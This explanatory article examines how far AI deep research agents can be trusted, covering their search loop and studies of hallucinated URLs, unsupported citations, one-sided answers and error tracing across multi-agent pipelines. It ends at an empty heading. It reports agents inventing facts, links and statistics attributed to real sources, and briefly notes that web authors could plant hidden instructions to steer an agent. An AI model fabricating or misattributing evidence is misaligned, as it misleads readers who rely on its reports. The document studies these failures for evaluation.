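# How far AI research agents can be trusted, and how their reports are evaluated

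## What a research agent does and what trusting its report requires

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, reads what it finds and decides what to look up next, then writes an answer with citations. A language model is a neural network that produces text. On its own, it can use only what it retained from training, but search tools give it access to current pages. Research agents that return a short answer, such as a name or a date, are called search agents. Those that return a long, structured report with citations are called deep research systems. *SurveyWeave* (2026) lists products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity among the commercial examples.

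OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) said the company's system could work through hundreds of online sources and deliver a report in 5 to 30 minutes. Few readers will open hundreds of sources afterwards, since avoiding that reading is much of the reason to use the product. OpenAI conceded in the same post that the system sometimes made up facts, might fail to tell authoritative information from rumour and often conveyed uncertainty badly. Citations do not solve these problems. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes an early research agent, observed that citations make answers look more authoritative and warned that people might therefore rely on those answers too heavily.

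Related systems, often called AI scientists, also run experiments and write up the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of these and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Agents that only search and report don't run experiments, but they too can finish a task without giving others a way to verify the result.

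### The loop

Someone might ask a deep research system whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. The system would first split the question into parts that a search engine can handle: which trials exist, how large a change they measured, whether people with high blood pressure respond differently, and who paid for the trials. In Google's product at launch, the user could revise this plan before the search began, according to Citron (2024), *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*.

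The agent then sends a query and gets back a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets (the line or two of text that a search engine prints under each result). It opens only some of the pages and keeps notes or extracts from them. One of the pages, a review article, mentions a large trial by name. The agent's next query includes that name, which it learned from the review. After a number of such rounds, the agent stops searching and writes its report, which in this case contains 40 claims and 50 citations, since some claims have more than one.

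Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, put the loop into a few symbols. Call the user's question q. At step t the agent has a history

hₜ = (q, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

that is, the question, everything the agent has observed so far (the o's) and every action it has already taken (the a's). From this history the model picks its next action, and there are three to choose from:

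- **Search** sends a query uₜ and returns Rₜ, a list of the k highest-ranked results, each with its title, address and snippet.
- **Fetch** takes one address and returns the content of that page, written c(url).
- **Stop** ends the loop.

A search agent then gives its answer with the evidence it collected. A deep research system writes a report r = f(q, D), where q is the question, D = {d₁, …, dₙ} is the pool of documents it has built up, and f is the language model that writes the text.

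Two features of this notation bear on trust. First, stopping is an action, and the model that picks the queries also decides when to stop, so nothing in the loop guarantees that it has gathered enough evidence by then. WebGPT also ended browsing when the model reached a limit on actions or quoted text. Second, f includes whatever the model retained from training. The model can therefore fill a gap in the pool from memory, and the resulting sentence looks the same as one based on a document.

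The history hₜ also contains the results of earlier searches, so a page can influence the next query. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to an open search service for researchers between June and December 2025. On average, 54% of the words that an agent added to a query had already appeared in text that the service returned earlier in the session. For queries that narrowed the previous one, the share was 78%. This is what one would expect if the agents took the words from the pages, but it does not prove that they did, because the logs record what the service returned and not what the models did with it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, point out that if pages already read determine later queries, whoever writes a page can steer the research.

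Extra rounds of searching can find evidence that the first search missed. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports results for one system on 830 questions from a benchmark that lists the relevant documents. The system had collected 78% of those documents after the first search and 95% by the end. But some rounds add little. In a sample of the sessions that Ning and colleagues studied, about a third of the moves from one query to the next were near-repeats, which mostly returned the same documents. Only 9% of the moves broadened the query, so an agent that starts with a narrow search seldom widens it, at least among the clients of that service. The logs do not include those clients' makers or models.

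Larger products spread the loop over several models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that draws up a plan and creates subagents, each with its own part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to create more. Once it has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to work out where the citations belong. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several planning agents settle on a research plan, other agents investigate and draft one section each, and a review of the assembled text then guides local revisions. In both systems, a claim passes through more models between the source and the report, and the model that writes a sentence may have seen only another model's summary of the source.

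### How research agents differ from one-round retrieval

Many applications that answer from documents do not run a loop. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program takes the user's question, fetches the passages most similar to it from a fixed collection, and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The program does not search again if it fetched the wrong passages. Luo and colleagues compare this arrangement with the two kinds of research agent roughly as follows.

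| | One-round retrieval | Search agent | Deep research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A curated or private collection | The open web, through a search service | The open web, including forum posts and PDFs, and private documents |
| Who writes the queries | The user, whose question serves as the query | The agent | A planner and, in many systems, subagents |
| Rounds of retrieval | One | Several, adapted to what came back | Tens to hundreds |
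| Output | A short answer | A short answer with citations | A long, structured report with citations |

Somebody has chosen the documents in a curated collection, but anyone can publish on the open web, so an outsider may plant false content or hidden instructions where the agent will read them. Errors are also harder to spot in a report than in a short answer, which a tester who knows the right answer can check at once. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) stresses that a report has to combine many sources into a coherent whole, and Luo and colleagues point out that readers will hardly notice one bad sub-conclusion among dozens of correct citations.

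In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to use a text browser. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task. Later researchers had models search during their step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach them when to search and how deeply to read. Google launched Deep Research in December 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity and Anthropic released products the same year. Google's developer page, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, lists two versions from April 2026, one of them built for speed.

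### Four conditions for relying on a cited claim

A claim here means one factual statement in a report that a reader can check separately. A sentence may contain several claims. For example, "In a trial of 120 people, the supplement lowered systolic blood pressure by 5 mmHg" contains one claim about the size of the trial and another about its result. A cited page supports a claim if a reader of that page would conclude that it states or implies the claim.

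To rely on a cited claim, a reader needs four conditions to hold:

1. The page exists.
2. The page supports the claim.
3. The claim is true.
4. The selection of evidence does not mislead.

The report on the supplement can fail each of these conditions separately. Suppose one of its 40 claims gives the result of a real trial, which the agent read about in a real journal article, but the address in the citation never existed. The claim is true and the choice of evidence is fair, but the reader cannot open the cited page. Strictly, the second condition fails along with the first, since a missing page cannot support anything. The claim still matches the article the agent read, and this agreement between what an agent writes and what it read is called faithfulness.

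Another claim puts the average fall in blood pressure at 3 mmHg and cites an article on the supplement's side effects, which has no blood pressure figures in it. The article exists, the figure is right, and the trials as a whole support it, so only the second condition fails. The claim may still be faithful, if the agent found the figure on one page and cited another. A claim can also be supported by its source without being faithful, if a model writes it from memory and a later step finds a page that supports it.

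A third claim repeats exactly what a published paper reports, but the claim is false because the paper contains a calculation error. The cited page exists and supports the claim, and the agent left out no trial that it should have cited. The claim is faithful to its source but lacks factual accuracy, which is agreement between what the agent writes and the world. More sources may not help, because several pages may have copied the error from the same paper. Luo and colleagues caution that agreement among sources does not imply truth.

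Now suppose that five claims each describe a trial in which pressure fell. All five are true and supported by the cited pages, but the report omits seven other trials that found no change. Someone who checks each claim will find no errors and still get the wrong idea about the supplement. Nakano and colleagues saw this danger in their own training method, which rewarded the model for references that human raters would find convincing, whether or not those references represented the evidence fairly.

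The fourth condition thus applies to a set of claims, and often to the report's conclusion, more than to any single sentence. The other three can be scored claim by claim, but a good score on one of them can make the report seem more reliable than it is. If two of the 40 claims failed each of these three conditions, and no claim failed more than one, every score would be 95%, but six claims, or 15%, would be unreliable.

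Published scores often measure less than their names suggest. Anthropic graded its system with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. One criterion was "factual accuracy", which Anthropic explained as whether the claims match the sources. In the terms used here, that is closer to support or faithfulness, because the claim copied from the mistaken paper would pass. There is a practical reason to grade this way. Nakano and colleagues argued that raters can judge whether sources back a claim far more easily than whether an arbitrary claim is true, and that raters agree more when their instructions are clearer.

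The effort of checking rises from the first condition to the fourth. A program can test whether an address opens. A person or an LLM judge has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from outside the cited page, and often expertise. To judge the selection, a checker has to know what the agent could have cited but did not, which may mean redoing part of the research. Anthropic's human testers found a selection problem in early versions of its system. The agents kept choosing content farms, which are sites that turn out pages to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Anthropic reports that adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

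## How often citations fail to support the text

A reader can rely on a citation only if the link opens, the page is on the topic of the claim, and the page supports the claim. In the report on the supplement, an address that returns an error fails the first of these tests. The article on side effects, cited for the average fall in blood pressure, opens and is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Someone who opens the link and glances at the headline could easily mistake it for good evidence.

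### Scores for a whole report

Researchers turn these tests into scores by counting. Citation recall starts from the claims, and citation precision starts from the citations:

citation recall = claims that their cited pages support ÷ claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

For links, the calculation is a subtraction:

hallucinated URLs = non-resolving URLs − stale URLs

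A URL is non-resolving if the server returns an error or the connection fails. Some non-resolving URLs are stale, meaning a web archive holds a copy, so the page once existed. The rest have no archived copy and count as hallucinated, because they probably never existed.

The report on the supplement has 40 claims and 50 citations. Suppose all 40 claims need a citation and the cited pages support 20 of them. Citation recall is then 20/40, or 50%. If 30 of the 50 citations support their claims, citation precision is 30/50, or 60%. (This is possible if ten of the supported claims have two good citations each, the other ten have one, and the 20 unsupported claims have one bad citation each.) Five of the 50 links do not open, but the archive has copies of two of those pages, so the share of hallucinated URLs is (5 − 2)/50, or 6%.

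A system can improve one score without improving the others. If it deleted the 20 bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50%, since half the claims would still lack support. Precision also depends on how the grader treats dead links. Leaving out the five in the original report would give 30/45, or 67%.

Scores were already low in 2023, when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four early AI search products. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). The answers still seemed useful, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. Those products are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest.

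### Links that do not open

The study that Rao and colleagues published in April 2026 covers only the link test, but on a large scale. They took answers that ten systems had given to the 100 research questions in DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark in Chinese and English. Two of the ten were deep research systems, from Google and OpenAI. The other eight were language models that searched the web in a single step before they answered. The ten systems produced about 23,000 addresses between them. (The abstract gives 53,090, which appears to include 13 other systems that the authors left out of the analysis.)

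A program requested each address and counted it as non-resolving if the server returned an error or did not answer. The authors made an exception for error 403, which many publishers' servers send to turn away automated visitors. The program then looked up every dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Five of the ten systems show the range of results:

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated |
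|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Across all ten systems, between 3% and 13% of addresses were hallucinated URLs. The paper concludes that deep research systems do worse than single-search models, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. However, this difference comes mainly from Google's system, which supplied almost three quarters of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models. Comparing two modes of the same Google model is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 4.8% when it searched once and 13.3% when it ran as Deep Research. In Deep Research mode it gave 113 addresses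 per question, or about 15 hallucinated URLs per report. OpenAI's system gave 41 addresses per question and averaged between one and two hallucinated URLs per report.

For four of OpenAI's single-search models, the archive had no copy of any dead link. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models composed those addresses instead of copying them from search results, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

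The study also put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to three other models and checked 168,021 web addresses. About 8% were dead links, which include real pages that have since disappeared. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The addresses came from the records of the models' search tools, which appear to list what each search returned as well as what the model cited. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how often web pages in those fields move or vanish, and how current the search index is, as much as the models' behavior.

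#### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but their method does not justify this. The formula subtracts stale URLs from non-resolving ones, so a real page that went offline before the archive could copy it is still counted as hallucinated. They concede this in a footnote. In the worked example, if one of the three dead links without an archived copy once led to a real page, the correct rate is 4%, not 6%. The archive's coverage is incomplete and uneven, and recently published pages have had less time to enter it.

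The count of non-resolving links can also include live pages. The program counted error 429, which a server sends after too many requests, as non-resolving. When the authors reopened 110 such addresses from the experts' questions in a real browser, 99.1% of the pages were live. Of 65 addresses where the connection had failed, about half belonged to working sites. These miscounted pages still raise the published rates, though perhaps only slightly, because most of the 429 errors came from Reddit, and the authors reclassified Reddit links as live for that part of the study.

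Other errors push the rates down. Some sites answer any address under their name with an ordinary page, so an invented address there would count as live. An invented address could also match an archived error page and count as stale. The authors' main argument for a lower bound is that 89% of a sample of ambiguous addresses turned out to be live or behind a block. That is a good reason not to count ambiguous addresses as dead, but it doesn't show whether the dead addresses without archived copies were invented. The 3–13% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

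#### Repairing links

The same authors released urlhealth, an 83-line program that tests whether a link opens and, if the server reports the page does not exist, looks for an archived copy. They gave it to three models for 435 of the experts' questions, so the models could check their links and replace bad ones over several rounds. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

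Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, listing 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely hallucinated and another 0.6% as dead. That table covers every address a model proposed and may include some it later withdrew, but the paper does not explain the difference. The program also could not classify about 20% of the addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude, or 10% of Gemini's, mostly because sites blocked it. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, benefited less from the tool. It kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were not live.

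A model can pass the tool's check by replacing a dead link with any live page, even an irrelevant one, and the study did not test whether the replacements supported the claims. If the report on the supplement replaced its five dead links with live but irrelevant pages, its share of hallucinated URLs would fall from 6% to zero, but its citation precision would stay at 60%.

A September 2026 study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues), found lower rates. It applied the same categories to conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to answers that models released between February and May 2026 gave to 1,000 prompts. In both sets, 1–2% of the cited addresses were hallucinated URLs. Newer models may well invent fewer addresses, but these were ordinary chat replies with a handful of citations each, so the results do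 not show whether deep research systems do too.

### Pages that open but lack the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied all three tests. The authors work at the consultancy PwC and published the study in May 2026. They ran 14 language models in the same research agent, with instructions on how to cite and a minimum amount of searching, so their results describe the models in that setup and not the commercial deep research products. A program extracted each claim and its citation from the finished report and fetched the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The results for seven of the models were:

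| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links opened. Among the 11 frontier models, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, over 80% of the citations were on topic, but only 39–77% supported the claim. The three open-source models produced a cited report in only 17–40% of attempts, so their scores cover few reports.

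The last column, "factual accuracy" in the paper, compares claims with sources, as Anthropic's criterion of that name does. It is closest to citation precision because it counts pairs of claims and citations. A pair scored zero if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. GPT-5 Mini scored 39%, but some of the claims in the other 61% of pairs may be true.

#### How the method could affect the scores

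The program that extracts the claims splits the report into sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Suppose the first sentence of a passage introduces some trials, the second draws an inference from them, and the third gives a fall of 5 mmHg and cites an article that reports it. The program pairs all three sentences with the article, and two of the pairs may fail even though the model meant to cite the article only for the figure. The score is then one in three instead of one in one. Onweller and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a single reference often supports several claims. Sometimes it does, but the rule lowers the scores of models that mix cited facts with their own reasoning.

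Good citations can also fail when each is checked against its sentence separately. The sentence "In a trial of 120 people, the supplement lowered systolic blood pressure by 5 mmHg" might cite one page for the size of the trial and another for its result. Together the two pages support the sentence, but a strict judge would fail both because neither supports all of it alone.

The judge of topical relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 English words. Onweller and colleagues do not give a limit for the judge of support. If the same limit applied, that judge would miss a results table halfway down a long article and mark a correct citation to it as unsupported. A page's topic is usually clear from its opening, so truncation would produce this combination of high relevance and low support.

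To calibrate the judge that decides whether citations support the text, the authors reviewed between 50 and 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. Even if they had agreed with 90% of 50 decisions, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Spread evenly over 14 models, 100 decisions would be about seven per model, too few to show whether the judge was harsher on one model's writing style than on another's.

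The number of questions is also in doubt. The paper gives 130, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives rates such as 83.3%, 96.7% or 16.7%. All 14 rates fit a sample of 30 questions, or a multiple of 30. With so few reports per model, differences of a few points between models mean little.

These weaknesses make the exact percentages unreliable, but they would have to be severe to explain the whole gap between links that open and pages that support the claim, which was 22 points even for the best model. Amani and colleagues used a different method and found a similar problem. They split chat answers into claims and looked for support first in the citation right after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. The citation right after the claim supported only 30–46% of claims. On ChatGPT, Claude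 and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited pages. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of the pages, and a judge rated these as less factual than the others. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the automated decisions about support in a random sample.

Some measurements are higher. Rao and colleagues report that DeepResearch Bench's own citation check measured citation precision at 78% for OpenAI's deep research system and 94% for a Claude model with search, both from 2025. That check assumes that a grader can retrieve the cited pages, and leaving out dead links raises precision, as in the worked example. None of these percentages shows which component caused a mismatch. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) investigates this by comparing report sentences with the notes that the writing model received from other agents.

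### Whether more searching helps

Onweller and colleagues tested whether letting an agent search for longer improves its citations. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on tool calls, from 2 to 150, and measured the share of citations that supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
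| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were on topic. The paper reports an average drop in support of about 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79% of its starting score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the models still find relevant pages but confuse the facts in them as the pages accumulate. That is plausible, but the limit on tool calls may also change what the agent writes. An agent that can make 150 calls has material for detailed comparisons, which are harder to match to a single page than the simple claims an agent might make after only two calls. If its reports also contain longer passages between citations, the extraction rule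 would create more failing pairs. The paper does not give report lengths at each limit, so readers cannot separate these effects from overload.

The paper also doesn't give the number of citations at each limit. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% would result from 11 supporting citations out of 14, so the steep first drop may start from a very small sample. The last drop, from 37% to 17%, is also hard to reconcile with the main benchmark, where the same model scored 48%. The paper reports between 73 and 211 tool calls for the frontier models on that benchmark. If those are calls per question, GPT-5.4 searched heavily and still did much better than the depth test would predict. Claude's score of 54% on the main benchmark fits its depth-test curve well.

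In this setup, however, both models' citations got worse as they searched more, and Claude's did so steadily. Extra rounds can still bring in relevant documents, so an agent could collect better evidence while getting worse at matching each claim to its source.

### Comparing every claim with every source

The scores described so far compare a statement only with the pages cited for it. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, compares each statement with every source that the system lists, which shows whether a better citation was available. It records the results in two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix C, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if statement i cites source j, and 0 otherwise. In the support matrix S, Sᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports statement i, whether or not the statement cites it.

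Take three statements from the report on the supplement and three listed pages, with both matrices in one table:

| | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | cited, supports | supports | – |
| Statement 2 | – | cited | supports |
| Statement 3 | – | cited, supports | – |

There are three citations, four cases of support, and two cells where a citation and support coincide. The formulas for the two citation measures are:

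citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Cᵢⱼ = 2/3

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Sᵢⱼ = 2/4

Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. Citation thoroughness is stricter than citation recall. Statement 1 has a good citation to page A, which is enough for recall, but it loses marks for thoroughness because it does not cite page B as well. The full set has eight measures:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
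|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | The answer to a debate question lacks statements for one side | Not a debate question |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and its tone is as confident as possible | Not a debate question |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help to answer the question | 3/3 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 1/3 (page C) |
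| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 0/3 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support all the supported statements | 2/3 (pages B and C) |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations where the source supports the statement | 2/3 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all cases of support that the answer cites | 2/4 |

Statement 2 shows why the measures need to be read together. It cites page B, which does not support it, but does not cite page C, which does. Because page C is among the listed pages, the statement does not count as unsupported, but a reader who follows the citation will not find support for it.

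In one study, nine public search and deep research products answered 303 questions through their ordinary web pages, 168 on contested issues and 135 from experts in various fields. The results are reported as of August 27, 2025. Citation accuracy for the deep research products ranged from about 40% to 80%, with GPT-5 with deep research highest at 79.1%. Perplexity's deep research mode reached 58.0%. Gemini's result is uncertain because the paper gives 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text. Although You.com's ARI product listed about 199 sources per answer, only 39.3% of its citations were accurate.

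Some of the other results look wrong. In the table, listed sources supported only 2.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode, although 58% of its citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. For three of the seven systems, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions give no reason for this, since the first is a share of all statements and the second is a share of the relevant ones. GPT-5 with deep research scored 87.5% on relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness alike. This may be coincidence, but an error in calculation or copying seems more likely, so these columns deserve less weight than citation accuracy.

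Citation accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of listed pages that the program failed to retrieve. They also used an LLM judge to fill in the support matrix. Its decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

#### One-sided answers

The debate questions address the fourth condition for relying on a report, that its selection of evidence does not mislead. The researchers took the questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and worded them to lean one way. One asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An LLM judge labelled each statement in the answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the view in the question.

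GPT-5 with deep research gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in Think Deeper mode did so for 94.8%. You.com's ARI was the exception, with no one-sided answers. When GPT-5 received opposite versions of the same question, its answers supported whichever side each version implied. Even if every citation in such answers supported the text, two people who asked opposite questions would reach opposite conclusions.

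The measure is crude. A person who asks for the reasons behind one position may want only those reasons, so a one-sided answer is not necessarily a failure. The measure also counts an answer as balanced if it has 30 statements for one side and only one against. Answers from the deep research products were worded more cautiously than those from the quick search products. Fewer than 20% of the deep research answers were both one-sided and highly confident, compared with 19–82% for quick search.

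DeepTRACE does not test whether an answer is correct or whether its sources are reliable. In an August 2026 survey of the field, Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that covered every step from the claim to the citation, to the passage in the source, and to the source's reliability.

### Results for newer systems

Newer models have since replaced most of the systems in these studies. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent systems on 40 questions in Chinese and English and scored them from 0 to 100 for evidence, among other qualities. For evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6, Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1, and Qwen Deep Research scored lowest, at 39.6.

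The evidence score covers the quality of sources as well as whether they support the claims, so GPT-6's 86.1 does not mean that 86% of its citations supported their claims. Part of the score also comes from comparing each report with the other systems' reports on the same question. A system's score can therefore fall because its competitors improved. The judge also checked only the claims it considered important enough to affect the result.

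People who compared 80 pairs of reports agreed with the judge's preference on evidence in 58.75% of cases, the lowest agreement for any of the five qualities that Wu and colleagues measured. The wide gap between the top and bottom systems suggests that products still differ a good deal in how well they back up their reports. But the gap can't be used to tell whether support has improved from the 39–77% that Onweller and colleagues measured on earlier models.

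## Where errors enter between the page and the report

Open-source deep research systems with several agents tend to divide the work the same way. A searcher condenses the pages a search returns, a researcher uses the condensed text to write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report.

Suppose a journal article on the blood pressure supplement contains the sentence "Among 120 people with high blood pressure, the supplement lowered systolic pressure by 5 mmHg." The searcher shortens this to "In a trial of 120 people, the supplement lowered systolic pressure by 5 mmHg", which drops the patients' condition. The researcher has also read a trial registry, so it writes that a trial funded by the manufacturer found a fall of 5 mmHg. It cites only the article, which does not mention the funding. The orchestrator copies this note into the report without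 the citation. The reader sees one uncited sentence and cannot tell that each of the three agents left something out.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which Hirsch, Wan and colleagues published in August 2026, presents a method for finding the agent that introduced an error. The method compares each agent's output only with the text that the agent received, whereas the usual check compares the finished report with the cited web pages. It assumes that the inputs are correct, so an agent that faithfully repeats another agent's mistake passes.

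The test takes one sentence s that needs a citation and goes through five steps:

1. A language model copies out every passage p in the agent's inputs that supports s. If the passages together do not fully support s, the error is a hallucination.
2. The model identifies the citations C(p) attached to each passage.
3. The program removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support s, the error is reliance on uncited input.
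4. The model identifies the citations C(s) attached to the sentence. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. The program keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, so that C(p) ⊆ C(s). If these do not support s, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

In the example, the researcher's sentence fails at step 5 because the funding came from the registry, and the orchestrator's sentence fails at step 4. The searcher's summary passes because the article supports the shorter sentence. The method tests only what an agent wrote, so it can easily miss what the agent left out.

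To trace an error in a finished report, the program starts with a sentence that its citations do not support and tests the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes, the program tests the agent that wrote the supporting passages and keeps working backward until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

One such trace involved a new US Space Force office for activity near the Moon. The searcher's summary included a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the URLs that came with the summary. The orchestrator included both in the report, so the reader got an invented claim with links to real, relevant articles. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud servers, including commands that did not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed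 the procedure into a vaguer recommendation, which made the invention harder to notice.

### Error rates in three open-source systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. They used 20 English questions and sampled 110 to 200 sentences or extracts from each component. The table gives the share of samples in which the judge, GPT-5 mini, found an error.

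| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher: summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts the chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

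Agents that condensed a single page made few errors, while most that combined several pages made many. TrajectoryKit gives the clearest evidence because it uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role. Its error rate rises from 14.9% for single-page summaries to 50.0% for the researcher and 92.5% for the orchestrator. In the other two systems, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the researcher, which may explain why it makes fewer errors. Combining more pages could also be one reason citations got worse in the tests that gave agents more tool calls.

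To check the method, two people each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The method's label matched the human label exactly for 76% of the sentences. With only 50 sentences, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and the check did not cover the other two systems. The difference between 0.9% and 6.4% therefore means little, but the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 14.9% to 92.5%.

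#### Which agent gets the blame

In the finished reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. According to the trace, the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of AI-Q's errors and the researcher for 14.8%. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the reporter each accounted for about half of the errors, and in TrajectoryKit the orchestrator accounted for all of them.

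AI-Q's orchestrator had a much lower error rate than its researcher, yet 84.7% of the final errors were traced to the orchestrator. Part of the reason could be that the trace begins at the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. Earlier agents may therefore also have mishandled some of the sentences counted in the 84.7%.

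Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's recall was low partly because its reports sometimes cited internal note numbers, which are useless to a reader, instead of web addresses. Worse, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to attribute invented statistics to real sources.

#### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. They either gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, or instructed it not to use information without citations. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction, while the reports' quality scores hardly changed. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so a gain of five points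 could be partly due to chance.

The instruction reduced uncited output's share of the orchestrator's errors from 48% to 13%, but the combined share for reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations rose from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator apparently began to cite more of its sentences without always citing all the pages they needed.

### How searching and writing go wrong

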